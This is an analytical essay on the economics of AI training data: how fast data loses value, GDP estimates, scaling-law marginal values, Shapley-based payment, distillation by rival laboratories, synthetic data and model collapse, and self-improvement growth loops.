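The faster data ages, the more of its value other laboratories lose while one laboratory hoards it. If a laboratory bought exclusive rights to a dataset for three years, text about world news would lose half its value to other laboratories before they could use it, and text about history about 1%, at the rates measured on Reddit. Ageing also reduces what a producer can earn. At an interest rate of 5%, a dataset that initially earns $1 million a year is worth about $3.5 million if its value decays like that of world news and about $18.5 million if it decays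 like that of history. But society's benefit from the dataset shrinks in the same way, so ageing alone does not cause underprovision.

### Free services and missing GDP

A company that profits from its customers' data has a reason to charge them less, and may even give its product away. Bhutani and colleagues give the example of someone trading data worth $1 for food worth $1. No money changes hands, so GDP doesn't include the trade. Most purchases probably include a smaller discount for data. In a Columbia Business School summary of the research, Veldkamp proposes that companies offer customers two prices, one if they share their data and one if they don't. The difference would show economists what the data is worth.

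Without such prices, estimates depend on models. Farboodi and Veldkamp conclude that US GDP should have been 3 to 6% higher in the years 2003 to 2018. They chose parameters that reproduced the path of GDP, an official estimate that businesses invested $72 billion in their own data in 2003, and a finding that firms invest 7.5% less when uncertainty rises by one percentage point. They then calculated how much value firms would lose if they missed a single year's new data. (They put the $72 billion at 0.25% of GDP, but US GDP was about $11.5 trillion that year, which makes it about 0.6%. According to their tests, this starting value has little effect after five years.)

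Bhutani and colleagues put the figure at 1.5% of GDP. They compared listed firms' sales forecasts with actual sales and found that the median firm's own data reduced its squared forecast error by 71%. Given the link between errors and profits described above, this reduction raises the firm's gross profit by about 1.4%. A year's new data was worth roughly $700 per employee in 2002 prices. They multiplied this by the number of workers in the United States, and then by two. If only the firms in their sample had valuable data, the estimate would be 0.1% of GDP, so most of it depends on assuming that other employers resemble listed companies.

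Bhutani and colleagues doubled their figure because GDP omits both the discount that customers receive and the lasting asset that the firm acquires, which national accounts would treat as investment if it were a machine. Farboodi and Veldkamp count only the discount. Doing the same for the Bhutani estimate lowers it to about 0.75%, which leaves a fourfold to eightfold gap between the studies.

Most of this gap seems to come from depreciation. Bhutani and colleagues estimate that the median firm's data loses 76% of its value in a year. With Farboodi and Veldkamp's parameters, a data stock of 50, which corresponds to the average squared error in Bhutani and colleagues' study, would lose only about 8%. Farboodi and Veldkamp based the drift on national productivity, which changes slowly, whereas Bhutani and colleagues used individual firms' revenue relative to their assets, which is much more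 volatile.

A year's data is therefore worth far more in total in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model. In 2003 its total value was about ten times its first-year value. The first-year value rose from 0.25% of GDP to roughly 1% by 2018. Bhutani and colleagues' estimate of 0.75%, nearly all of which comes from the first year, falls within that range. The two studies roughly agree on what new data is worth at first but disagree on how long that value lasts. Revenue is the better guide for data about a firm's own customers, which favours the lower estimate. Neither study estimates the value of the text, code or expert answers that developers use to train AI models.

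### When the market produces enough data

If data were fully nonrival, a competitive firm would sell copies of all its data to everyone. Farboodi and Veldkamp prevent this in their model by assuming that a seller loses a fraction ι (iota) of whatever it sells. Suppose ι is 0.1 and a firm sells one observation to each of 50 buyers. The buyers gain 50 observations in total, and the firm loses the equivalent of 5. Data would be fully nonrival at ι = 0, while at ι = 1 the seller would give up as much as the buyer gained, as with a loaf of bread.

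On this assumption, and with firms too small to influence prices, they prove that the market's long-run outcome is efficient. Firms produce and trade the right amount of data because its price equals its value to society. A planner could not do better, since it too could obtain data only by producing goods and would face the same loss whenever data changed hands. This directly challenges the claim of underprovision, because data in the model needs no subsidy even though it is at least partly nonrival, arises as a by-product and can have increasing returns.

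The result depends heavily on what the seller's loss represents. Farboodi and Veldkamp suggest it could be a transaction cost, the effect of privacy rules or a loss of market power. A transaction cost uses up resources, so a planner would have to accept it. But if a rival uses the data to win $5 million of profit from the seller, the rival gains what the seller loses. A planner would ignore this transfer and share more data than the market does. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms hoard data because they fear such losses.

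The model also avoids Romer's problem of how competitive firms can pay for a nonrival input. Its firms have diminishing returns to machines, and with Farboodi and Veldkamp's 40% capital share, roughly 60% of revenue remains after paying for machines. Firms can use this surplus to pay for data. Romer's replication argument implies that a second factory could use the same forecasts, and competition from such expansion would eliminate the surplus, but the model does not allow for second factories.

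When Farboodi and Veldkamp add business stealing, the market produces and trades too much data. Suppose better forecasts would improve each firm's product by 2 units, but rivals' better forecasts reduce it by 1, because they attract some of the customers whom the product would have suited best. Each firm invests as if data were worth 2, while society gains only 1. In the extreme case, the losses cancel the gains completely and data has no social value, yet firms still pay for it. (The printed equation has a minus sign where these results require a plus.)

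This excess follows from the kind of spillover they chose to add. According to the Columbia summary, spillovers can be positive or negative. If other firms benefited from one firm's data without paying, the market would produce too little data. The model shows that nonrivalry alone does not establish underprovision, but it cannot determine which spillover is larger for training data.

*Data-Driven Automation* assumes that all producers share their data free, so nobody takes into account what it is worth to others. The main inefficiency is in the mix of data. Suppose a hospital needs both diagnosis and surgery, and AI systems have plenty of data on diagnosis but little on surgery. A planner would move machines into surgery sooner than the market does, accepting less output now to collect surgical data faster. If tasks could easily replace each other, the planner would instead concentrate on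 those that already have the most data. Farboodi and colleagues keep the total number of machines fixed in this comparison, so the result does not show whether the economy produces too little data overall. They mention that AI companies pay doctors and lawyers to create data for tasks that machines cannot yet perform, but they regard this as a temporary "cold start" problem and leave it out of their main model.

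## What scaling laws say one more dataset is worth, 2020–2026

AI companies that pay doctors and lawyers for training data need to know how much another dataset would improve a model. Since 2020, researchers have studied this for language models by training many of them on different amounts of text and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the models' errors. The formula can be used to estimate the reduction in prediction error fairly precisely, but converting that reduction into money is much harder.

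### How error falls as text accumulates

A language model reads text as tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error, called loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At 25% the loss would be 1.39, and at 100% it would be zero.

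The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues there trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. E is a floor, which remains because no model can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows. A, B, α and β are constants, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated as

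L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Developers were then spending most of their additional computing power on larger models, as Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that these models were trained on too little text. Their model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Gopher. Training each model took roughly the same computing power, and Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad benchmark of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60%.

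In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reconstructed the data from a chart in the Chinchilla paper. The published constants fitted it poorly, and they estimated new ones:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The correction makes additional text less valuable at large scale. With the size of the model held fixed, doubling the amount of text lowers the loss by:

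| Text before doubling | 2022 fit | 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 0.060 | 0.044 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.017 | 0.008 |

In the corrected version, the first doubling raises the probability the model typically gives the right token by 4.5%, and the second raises it by 0.8%. The second doubling also takes 100 times as many new tokens, so each new token contributes about 1/540 as much on average. From 10 trillion tokens, even unlimited text would lower the loss by only another 0.037. Farboodi and Veldkamp's forecasting model has a similar limit. The 10-trillion row is an extrapolation, since the original experiments used at most about 500 billion tokens.

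### Repeated text and the remaining stock

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023 with models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that the first few repetitions are almost as good as new text. In their fit, a text of U tokens that the model sees again r times is worth

U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))]

tokens of new text. Four passes (r = 3) are worth 3.7 times the original text, 40 passes about 15 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times.

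Repetition limits what a sensible developer would pay for more text of a kind it already has. Training on a repeated token takes as much computing power as training on a new one, but the developer doesn't have to buy it. Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens and plans four passes over them. Buying another three trillion similar tokens and training on everything once instead would lower its model's loss by only about 0.001, according to the corrected formula.

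Better training methods can get more out of a limited stock of text. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University asked how well a developer could do with 200 million tokens and unlimited computing power. Larger models and more passes over the text eventually made predictions worse, because the models memorised the text instead of learning general patterns. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values prevented this, and averaging the predictions of several models improved them further. Together these methods matched what the usual approach would have achieved with about five times as much data. Kim and colleagues expect the advantage to persist with more text, but a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would be 50,000 times as large as theirs.

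Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that people had published the equivalent of about 300 trillion usable tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. OpenAI's figure of more than 10 trillion tokens for GPT-6 Astra is a lower bound, so it doesn't show how close developers are to that point.

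Oderinwale and Kazlauskas are much more optimistic about the data supply. They say models have used less than 0.01% of the world's available data, and that most of the rest sits in private databases or behind login pages. That percentage covers all data, including data from which a language model could learn little, so it is a poor guide to how much useful text remains.

Even if text ran out, the last of it would add little value. In the corrected formula, going from 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion lowers the loss by 0.026, which is less than the drop from doubling 100 billion tokens to 200 billion.

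### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

Laboratories rarely publish the loss of their best models, but *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, reports losses going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76. The typical probability of the correct token therefore rose from about 37% with GPT-3.5 to about 47% with the later model.

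Most of this improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

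More human text probably didn't cause such a sudden change, because halving the data term in the corrected Chinchilla formula takes 6.7 times as much text, and OpenAI is unlikely to have found that much within months. A change in the kind of text is more plausible. The test consists of code, so a developer could lower this loss by putting more code in the training mix. Raschka mentions this as one of the unglamorous ways to improve pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text). He would also like to see the chart plotted against computing power instead of dates, which would help show how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

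Some of the acceleration may be OpenAI catching up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years. This fits the catching-up explanation. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

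### Large in total, small at the margin

No language model would exist without text, yet a developer could lose almost any single collection of text without noticing. Both facts follow from the same curve. Suppose that a model's value is proportional to D^0.06, with the data elasticity that Jones and Tonetti preferred, and that 100 suppliers provide equal amounts of interchangeable data. The value lost when some of them withdraw is then:

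| Suppliers who withdraw | Value lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% |
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 99 | 24% |
| 100 | 100% |

If the model is worth $10 billion, a developer that already has the other 99 datasets would pay at most about $6 million for the last one. Paying all 100 suppliers that price would cost about $600 million, or 6% of the model's value, leaving 94% for computing power, staff and profit, even though the data is indispensable. If the suppliers could all refuse to sell together, they could demand far more than 6%.

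A low payment like this does not by itself mean that data is underprovided. That depends on how the cost of a 101st dataset compares with its total value to all developers. If five developers had $10 billion models and the same data, each would pay at most about $6 million for the new dataset, but together they would gain about $30 million from it, before subtracting any profit they take from one another.

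### Datasets with no close substitute

If a developer pays each supplier what it would lose without that supplier's data, the payments use up a small fraction of the data's total value when the datasets are interchangeable, but they can exceed that value when the datasets are complementary. Suppose one supplier has the only large collection of heart scans, and another has the only record of what later happened to the same patients. Together the two datasets could train a diagnostic model worth $10 million, but either would be useless alone. The developer would lose the whole $10 million if either supplier withdrew, so it would have to pay the two suppliers $20 million in total.

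The value of the same dataset can therefore differ greatly between buyers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that a dataset's value depends on what data the buyer already has and what the buyer wants to do. A hospital that has its patients' later records would pay up to $10 million for the scans, while a developer without those records might pay nothing.

A new skill can also appear only once there is enough data. If a translation system is good enough to sell only when at least 90 of 100 suppliers contribute data, ten can leave without reducing its value, but the eleventh departure eliminates that value entirely. A smooth curve like D^0.06 cannot represent such a threshold.

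Scaling laws can also hide the value of specialised data because they predict loss averaged over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the test text concerns crystal chemistry, and a new dataset cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 to 1. The average loss then falls by 0.0002. According to the corrected formula, adding 150 billion tokens of ordinary text to an initial 10 trillion would reduce the average loss by the same amount, but only the chemistry dataset would make the model much more useful to a materials company.

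### Dividing the value among suppliers

The simplest way to value a dataset is to train a model with and without it and compare the results. This comparison is misleading when datasets overlap. If two suppliers have identical collections, removing either one changes nothing, so each appears worthless, even though removing both could make the model much worse.

Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2019, addresses this problem with a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley had devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. It imagines the datasets arriving one at a time and records how much each improves the model when it arrives. A dataset's Shapley value is its average improvement over every possible order of arrival:

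value of dataset i = average of [V(S and i) − V(S)]

where S is the set of datasets that arrived before i, and V is the performance of a model trained on a given set. The owners of the heart scans and the patient records get $5 million each, because each adds $10 million when it comes second and nothing when it comes first. Two suppliers of identical data split its value equally.

Shapley values always add up to the whole value being divided, so each of the 100 interchangeable suppliers would get 1%, nearly 17 times what each adds at the margin. But this calculation assumes that data alone produced the model. If the developer also counts as a participant, and the data is worth nothing without the developer's computers and staff, the developer gets about 94% and the suppliers together get about 6%. The method doesn't determine who should count as a participant, and here that choice affects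 the shares more than anything about the data does.

Another difficulty is that nonrival goods are easy to copy. Suppose two suppliers have the same information, worth $90 million in total, and get $45 million each. If one submits its data twice under different names, there appear to be three identical suppliers, each owed $30 million, and the one that cheated collects $60 million. A payment scheme would need a way to detect such copies.

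Exact calculation is also impractical, since 100 datasets can form more than 10^30 combinations. Ghorbani and Zou instead sampled from the possible orders and found that data with low values often contained errors or unusual cases. Removing such data could improve the model. Retraining a frontier model even a few hundred times would be far too expensive, so later methods estimate contributions during a single training run. This makes them useful for choosing data, but their results are still in units of accuracy or loss.

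### From loss to money

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas use the term "translation gap" for the lack of any way to convert such technical measures into prices. To make that conversion, an economist would need to know how data changes loss, how loss changes what a model can do, and how much people will pay for the difference. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply elasticities along such chains to find the overall effect. Scaling laws provide only the first elasticity needed to price data, that of loss with respect to data.

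For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that 1% more text lowers the loss by about 0.007%. An overall data elasticity of 0.06 would then require each 1% fall in loss to raise the model's value by more than 8%. That is possible, but the scaling law provides no evidence for or against it.

It also gives no reason to expect the elasticity to stay at 0.06. If each 0.01 reduction in loss raises a model's value by 4.6%, the elasticity is 0.14 at one trillion tokens, 0.06 at 10 trillion, and 0.026 at 100 trillion. The fraction of a model's value that goes to data suppliers at the margin would then shrink as data grew. For the elasticity to stay constant, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, equal reductions in loss would have to become more valuable as the loss fell.

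Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, which would make the last few hundredths of the reduction in loss worth far more than earlier ones. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

Lowering loss is also only one way to make a model more capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) compares three OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but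 scores 137, below o1 and o3.

Developers use tasks with automatic checks in reinforcement learning, and these tasks helped produce gains that hardly appear in pretraining loss. Anyone who valued datasets by their effect on that loss would price these tasks near zero.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much models improve without lower loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, the capability score at a given loss rose 52% as fast as the score of the best such models, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading private models.

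According to Techkoll, METR found no matching acceleration in two capability indexes when OpenAI's loss fell sharply. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that this skill can drive benchmark scores separately from loss. If so, a dataset that teaches a model to reason for longer would need to be valued separately from one that teaches it to predict text.

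### Whether better algorithms make data more valuable

Algorithms have improved quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026. They list a lack of high-quality data as one thing that could slow further progress. But they also cite research that found most algorithmic progress to be "data-augmenting", meaning that it has the same effect as more data. If so, data would not become a bottleneck.

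Suppose a new method lets a model learn as much from one token as it used to learn from five. The data term in the corrected Chinchilla formula then shrinks by 44%, and adding another dataset reduces loss by 44% less. If buyers pay a fixed amount for each unit of loss reduction, that dataset is worth 44% less. But if the model's value is proportional to D^0.06, the model and each dataset's contribution to it are both worth 10% more. The same improvement in algorithms can therefore raise or lower the value of data.

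Better data efficiency makes a dataset more valuable if each doubling of data is worth more money than the previous one, and less valuable if each doubling is worth less. Ordinary web text probably loses value, because developers have so much of it and can train on it repeatedly. Data that helps a model cross the threshold to a valuable new ability, such as proving theorems, could gain value.

Algorithms that save computing power, by contrast, increase the demand for data, although training on the same text more than once can meet some of it. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and training text at about the same rate. A developer whose computing power goes four times as far would therefore want a model twice as large and twice as much text.

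Estimates of algorithmic progress may also include gains that come from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing power needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with a likely range of twofold to fiftyfold. It attributes much of this to filtering, better mixtures of text, and data aimed at particular tasks, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* likewise counts privately commissioned expert data among the sources of "algorithmic" progress.

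Epoch AI's main alternative to the better-data explanation is that a few innovations, such as the switch to the transformer design that language models now use, save more computing power as models grow. Epoch thinks neither explanation is enough on its own, but that better data explains more of the past year's progress, when the computing power used for training grew little. The Chinchilla formula cannot separate better data from better algorithms, because it counts every token equally. If a developer replaces 10 trillion tokens of raw web pages with 5 trillion well-chosen ones and gets a better model, the formula counts this as less data and a better algorithm.

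## Distillation, synthetic data and self-feeding growth, 2022–2026

Some of the better training data now comes from other models. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra partly on the output of earlier GPT models. If models can produce data that improves the next models, data works like the ideas in Romer's growth equation, where existing designs help researchers find new ones.

### From data to ideas and back

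Training data sets a model's parameters, and the finished model is an idea in Romer's sense. Its answers can train another model, and a few of them, such as a new proof or a faster algorithm, are ideas in their own right. Everything that passes from one step to the next is nonrival, but most of the steps also use up rival inputs:

| Step | Nonrival input | Rival inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Data, training methods | Chips, electricity, engineers |
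| Copying the model | Parameters | Almost none |
| Answering questions | Parameters | Chips and electricity for every answer |
| Checking the answers | Answers, checking programs | Chips for proofs and code, laboratories and experts for much else |
| Training the next model | Checked answers, older data | Chips, electricity, engineers |

Like the maker of disk drives, a firm that doubles its chips can answer twice as many questions without retraining the model. But the scarcest rival input limits the speed of the whole process. For example, a model that proposes a thousand battery materials a day is of limited use to a laboratory that can test only five a day.

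### How selling answers gives data away

To distil a model, a developer collects answers from a strong model (the teacher) and trains another model (the student) to make those answers more probable. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The student learns more from each question if it also gets the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 60% and another 40%, a single answer contains only one of them, and the student needs about 100 answers to estimate the split to within five percentage points. A company that sells only finished text therefore reveals less about its model per answer than one that also provides the probabilities.

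A buyer who collects enough finished text can still learn a great deal from it. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. At an assumed price of 10 cents an exchange, those answers would have cost about $1.6 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions. In September 2026, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

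Anthropic reports that in some of the exchanges DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and that laboratories may also use a teacher model to write thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. Developers otherwise pay experts to produce such grades and tasks.

These accusations come from competitors of the accused laboratories, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the student models improved. News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) summarises a review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one 2025 document, Alibaba Cloud researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to help prepare non-Chinese training data for smaller models. The review found that distillation was in mainstream industrial use in China but could not estimate how many firms use American models for it.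 A US official called distillation the main reason that Chinese models had come closer to American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers considered it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

Distillation weakens excludability more than Romer's model allows. In that model, rivals may study a patented widget but not make it, whereas distillation lets them use an AI model's answers to train their own. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts restrict this, though Karim (2026) asks in *Stealing the mind of a machine* whether it is theft if nobody can hold copyright in a model's answers.

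Sellers of models have less trouble with Arrow's paradox, in which buyers cannot judge information until they have it. A customer can test a model on ten questions without learning how to answer the next thousand. But each answer sold reveals a little of the information the seller wants to protect, and competitors can copy the skills customers use most the fastest. A dataset covering 10,000 rare drug interactions is harder to copy this way, because a competitor would have to ask the model about each one.

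Suppose a developer can pay experts $50 million for tasks that teach its model tax law, and the skill would add $5 million a month in profit until a competitor copies it. The developer needs a ten-month lead to recover the cost. It will commission the tasks if it expects a two-year lead, which would bring in $120 million, but not if it expects a copy after six months, which would limit the profit to $30 million. Copying reduces underuse, because more people get a cheap tax adviser, but it can increase underprovision. Leads may be short. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

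A seller that restricts access protects itself only if other sellers do the same. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports allegations that the two laboratories used OpenAI's model after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. If competing models have learned much the same things, the least protected model determines how excludable that knowledge is. Developers can also get answers that were already sold to other customers. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that buying up those customers' conversations is harder to stop than direct copying.

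However, distillation does not make the teacher's data free. A student model usually learns only some of the teacher's skills, and its developer still needs chips to train it. The original records also stay private. A competitor that copies a hospital's diagnostic software does not get the scans used to train it, so it cannot use them to study a disease the software was never trained to recognise.

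### When synthetic data adds information

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that reprocessing data cannot add information about the world. A model's output depends on its training data, the user's prompt and random numbers. If it writes a million descriptions of tumours, they contain no information about tumours beyond what was in the training data and the prompts.

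Reprocessing can still make information easier for a model to learn. In 2025 Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained models on web text that another model had rephrased. Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than those trained on ordinary text. But when the training budget was large, models trained on a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as those trained on ordinary text alone.

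Automatic checks can add something the model could not supply. Suppose a model succeeds in one of every 100 attempts at a set of hard theorems. It makes 10,000 attempts, a proof checker accepts about 100, and the developer trains the model on those. The checker has separated the valid proofs from the invalid ones, which the model could not do reliably. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information in the verdict, measured in bits, is

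−p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂ (1−p)

Checking whether a model's answer is right or wrong yields, on average, 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. Tasks are therefore most informative at medium difficulty, and they lose their value as the model masters them. A developer that relies on checked answers needs a steady supply of harder tasks, which people or other models have to write.

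The checker also has to be accurate. If a test suite wrongly passes 1% of faulty programs, and only 1% of the model's programs are correct, 10,000 attempts produce about 100 correct programs that pass and 99 faulty ones. About half of the new training data is wrong. Formal proof checkers rarely accept invalid proofs, but software tests often miss faults.

Simulations supply information about the rules their programmers put into them. A driving simulator can generate a million near-collisions that would be too dangerous to stage, but if it overstates the friction on icy roads, a car trained on it will brake too late on ice, so somebody has to measure the friction on a real road. For legal advice, nursing or teaching, there is often no simulator or automatic test, and a model that grades its own answers may repeat its errors.

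Cunningham and colleagues think developers may be able to expand the supply of data for later stages of training more easily than the supply of web text, partly because AI systems could help design training tasks. In their view, filtering web text probably gives a one-time boost.

### Model collapse

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiments on what they called model collapse, the degradation that occurs when models learn only from other models' output. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first had generated, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced repetitive nonsense.

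Sampling explains much of the loss. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of the original text, and each model learns from 1,000 words written by the previous one. The first generated dataset has a 37% chance of not containing the word. If the word is missing, the next model never learns it, so later models can't learn it either.

Each generation in the main experiment learned without any of the original text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it in every round, performance fell only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues went further the same year and kept all the earlier data, both human and synthetic. In the simple statistical model they analysed, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, n. Keeping it gives an error of

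e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

where e is the error of the first model, trained on human data alone. After ten generations the error is 10e if each dataset replaces the last, and 1.55e if they accumulate. It never exceeds 1.65e, even though human data becomes a tiny fraction of the total. Experiments with language and image models also found that accumulation prevented collapse. But an error of 1.55e is still higher than e, so in this model the synthetic data does harm, only not without limit.

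Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that enlarging a dataset can eventually stop improving the model if a fixed share of the data, even 1%, is flawed synthetic text. Developers therefore have a reason to filter out such text even when they have trillions of tokens.

Human data is nonrival, so developers can keep using text from before chatbots became common, and keeping it costs little more than storage. But that text goes out of date, and a model can learn about recent events only from recent text, which includes model-written pages. People who publish such pages save the effort of writing, but developers have to pay to find and remove them.

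### The case for a provenance subsidy

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov (2026), in *The Economics of Model Collapse*, builds a market model around this side effect. Producers sell human or model-generated data to developers, and each ignores how its sales affect the overall share of synthetic data, ρ (rho). The model's quality after t generations is

quality = initial quality × e^(−0.183 × t × ρ²)

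After ten generations, a model retains 98% of its quality if 10% of its training data is synthetic, 64% if 50% is, and 23% if 90% is. In an experiment with web text, the estimated coefficient was 0.181, close to the predicted value.

This formula depends only on the share of synthetic data, not on its quality or the amount of human data that remains. It therefore predicts the same damage from a million checked proofs as from a million pages of spam. When half the data is synthetic, it predicts that quality halves about every 15 generations and approaches zero, which contradicts the finding that errors stay bounded when developers keep their earlier data.

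The proposed remedy is a provenance subsidy, a payment for each unit of data that people produced. The paper gives the best subsidy as

s* = KL / (2κ)

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far generated text has drifted from human text, and κ (kappa) measures how much harm a given amount of drift does. The subsidy gets smaller as the harm gets worse. With a KL of 0.5, it would be 0.29 at the paper's κ of 0.85 and 0.15 if drift were twice as harmful. A subsidy meant to correct a side effect should equal the harm that one more unit prevents, so it should rise with κ. The paper's own derivation multiplies by κ at an earlier step and does not explain why the final formula divides by it.

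The simulated results also seem to conflict with the paper's theory. In the simulation, the subsidy cuts the synthetic share from 41% to 22%, and the model's quality falls by 1.1%. But the paper proves that quality cannot rise with the synthetic share, and its formula implies that such a cut should improve quality by about 24% after ten generations. Another effect of the subsidy, such as a reduction in total data, might explain the difference, but the paper doesn't identify one.

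A subsidy also works only if the government can tell who qualifies. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov proves that when only producers know where their data came from, no scheme based on what they report can always achieve the best outcome. If a government paid $10 for every thousand human-written words, people could generate the words with AI for a fraction of a cent and claim the money. The paper assumes that nobody forges provenance. In its simulation, mandatory disclosure achieves about three quarters of the subsidy's welfare gain. The paper describes disclosure as cheaper to run, but it is open to the same fraud.

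A narrower version of the argument still holds despite these problems. Unlabelled model-written text harms people who neither wrote it nor chose to use it, which may justify labelling rules or support for trustworthy records of recent events. The paper gives no reliable estimate of how large that support should be, and the harm it describes does not extend to synthetic data that has passed a reliable check.

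### Whether the loop restores Romer's equation

Steady growth in Romer's model requires new ideas to arrive in proportion to existing ones (φ = 1), and the evidence on research productivity puts φ well below that. AI could close the gap by another route. Cunningham and colleagues study a loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. Let E be the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient, with human researchers and chips held fixed:

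E = direct effect + (effect of capabilities on research × effect of efficiency on capabilities)

The direct effect is φ. If φ is −2, the product in brackets has to reach 3 to give E = 1, the condition in Romer's equation. If algorithms start out improving by 2% a year, then by the time they are ten times as efficient, their growth rate falls to 1.6% if E is 0.9, stays at 2% if E is 1, and rises to 2.5% if E is 1.1. A loop could sustain growth even though ideas get harder to find, but steady growth would require E to equal exactly 1. If E is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips.

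Using data up to mid-2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort were both growing about threefold a year, and estimated that multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. To sustain an acceleration, each additional point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from models that had gained 16 points, which works out at 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure an overestimate but think the gain per point is increasing.

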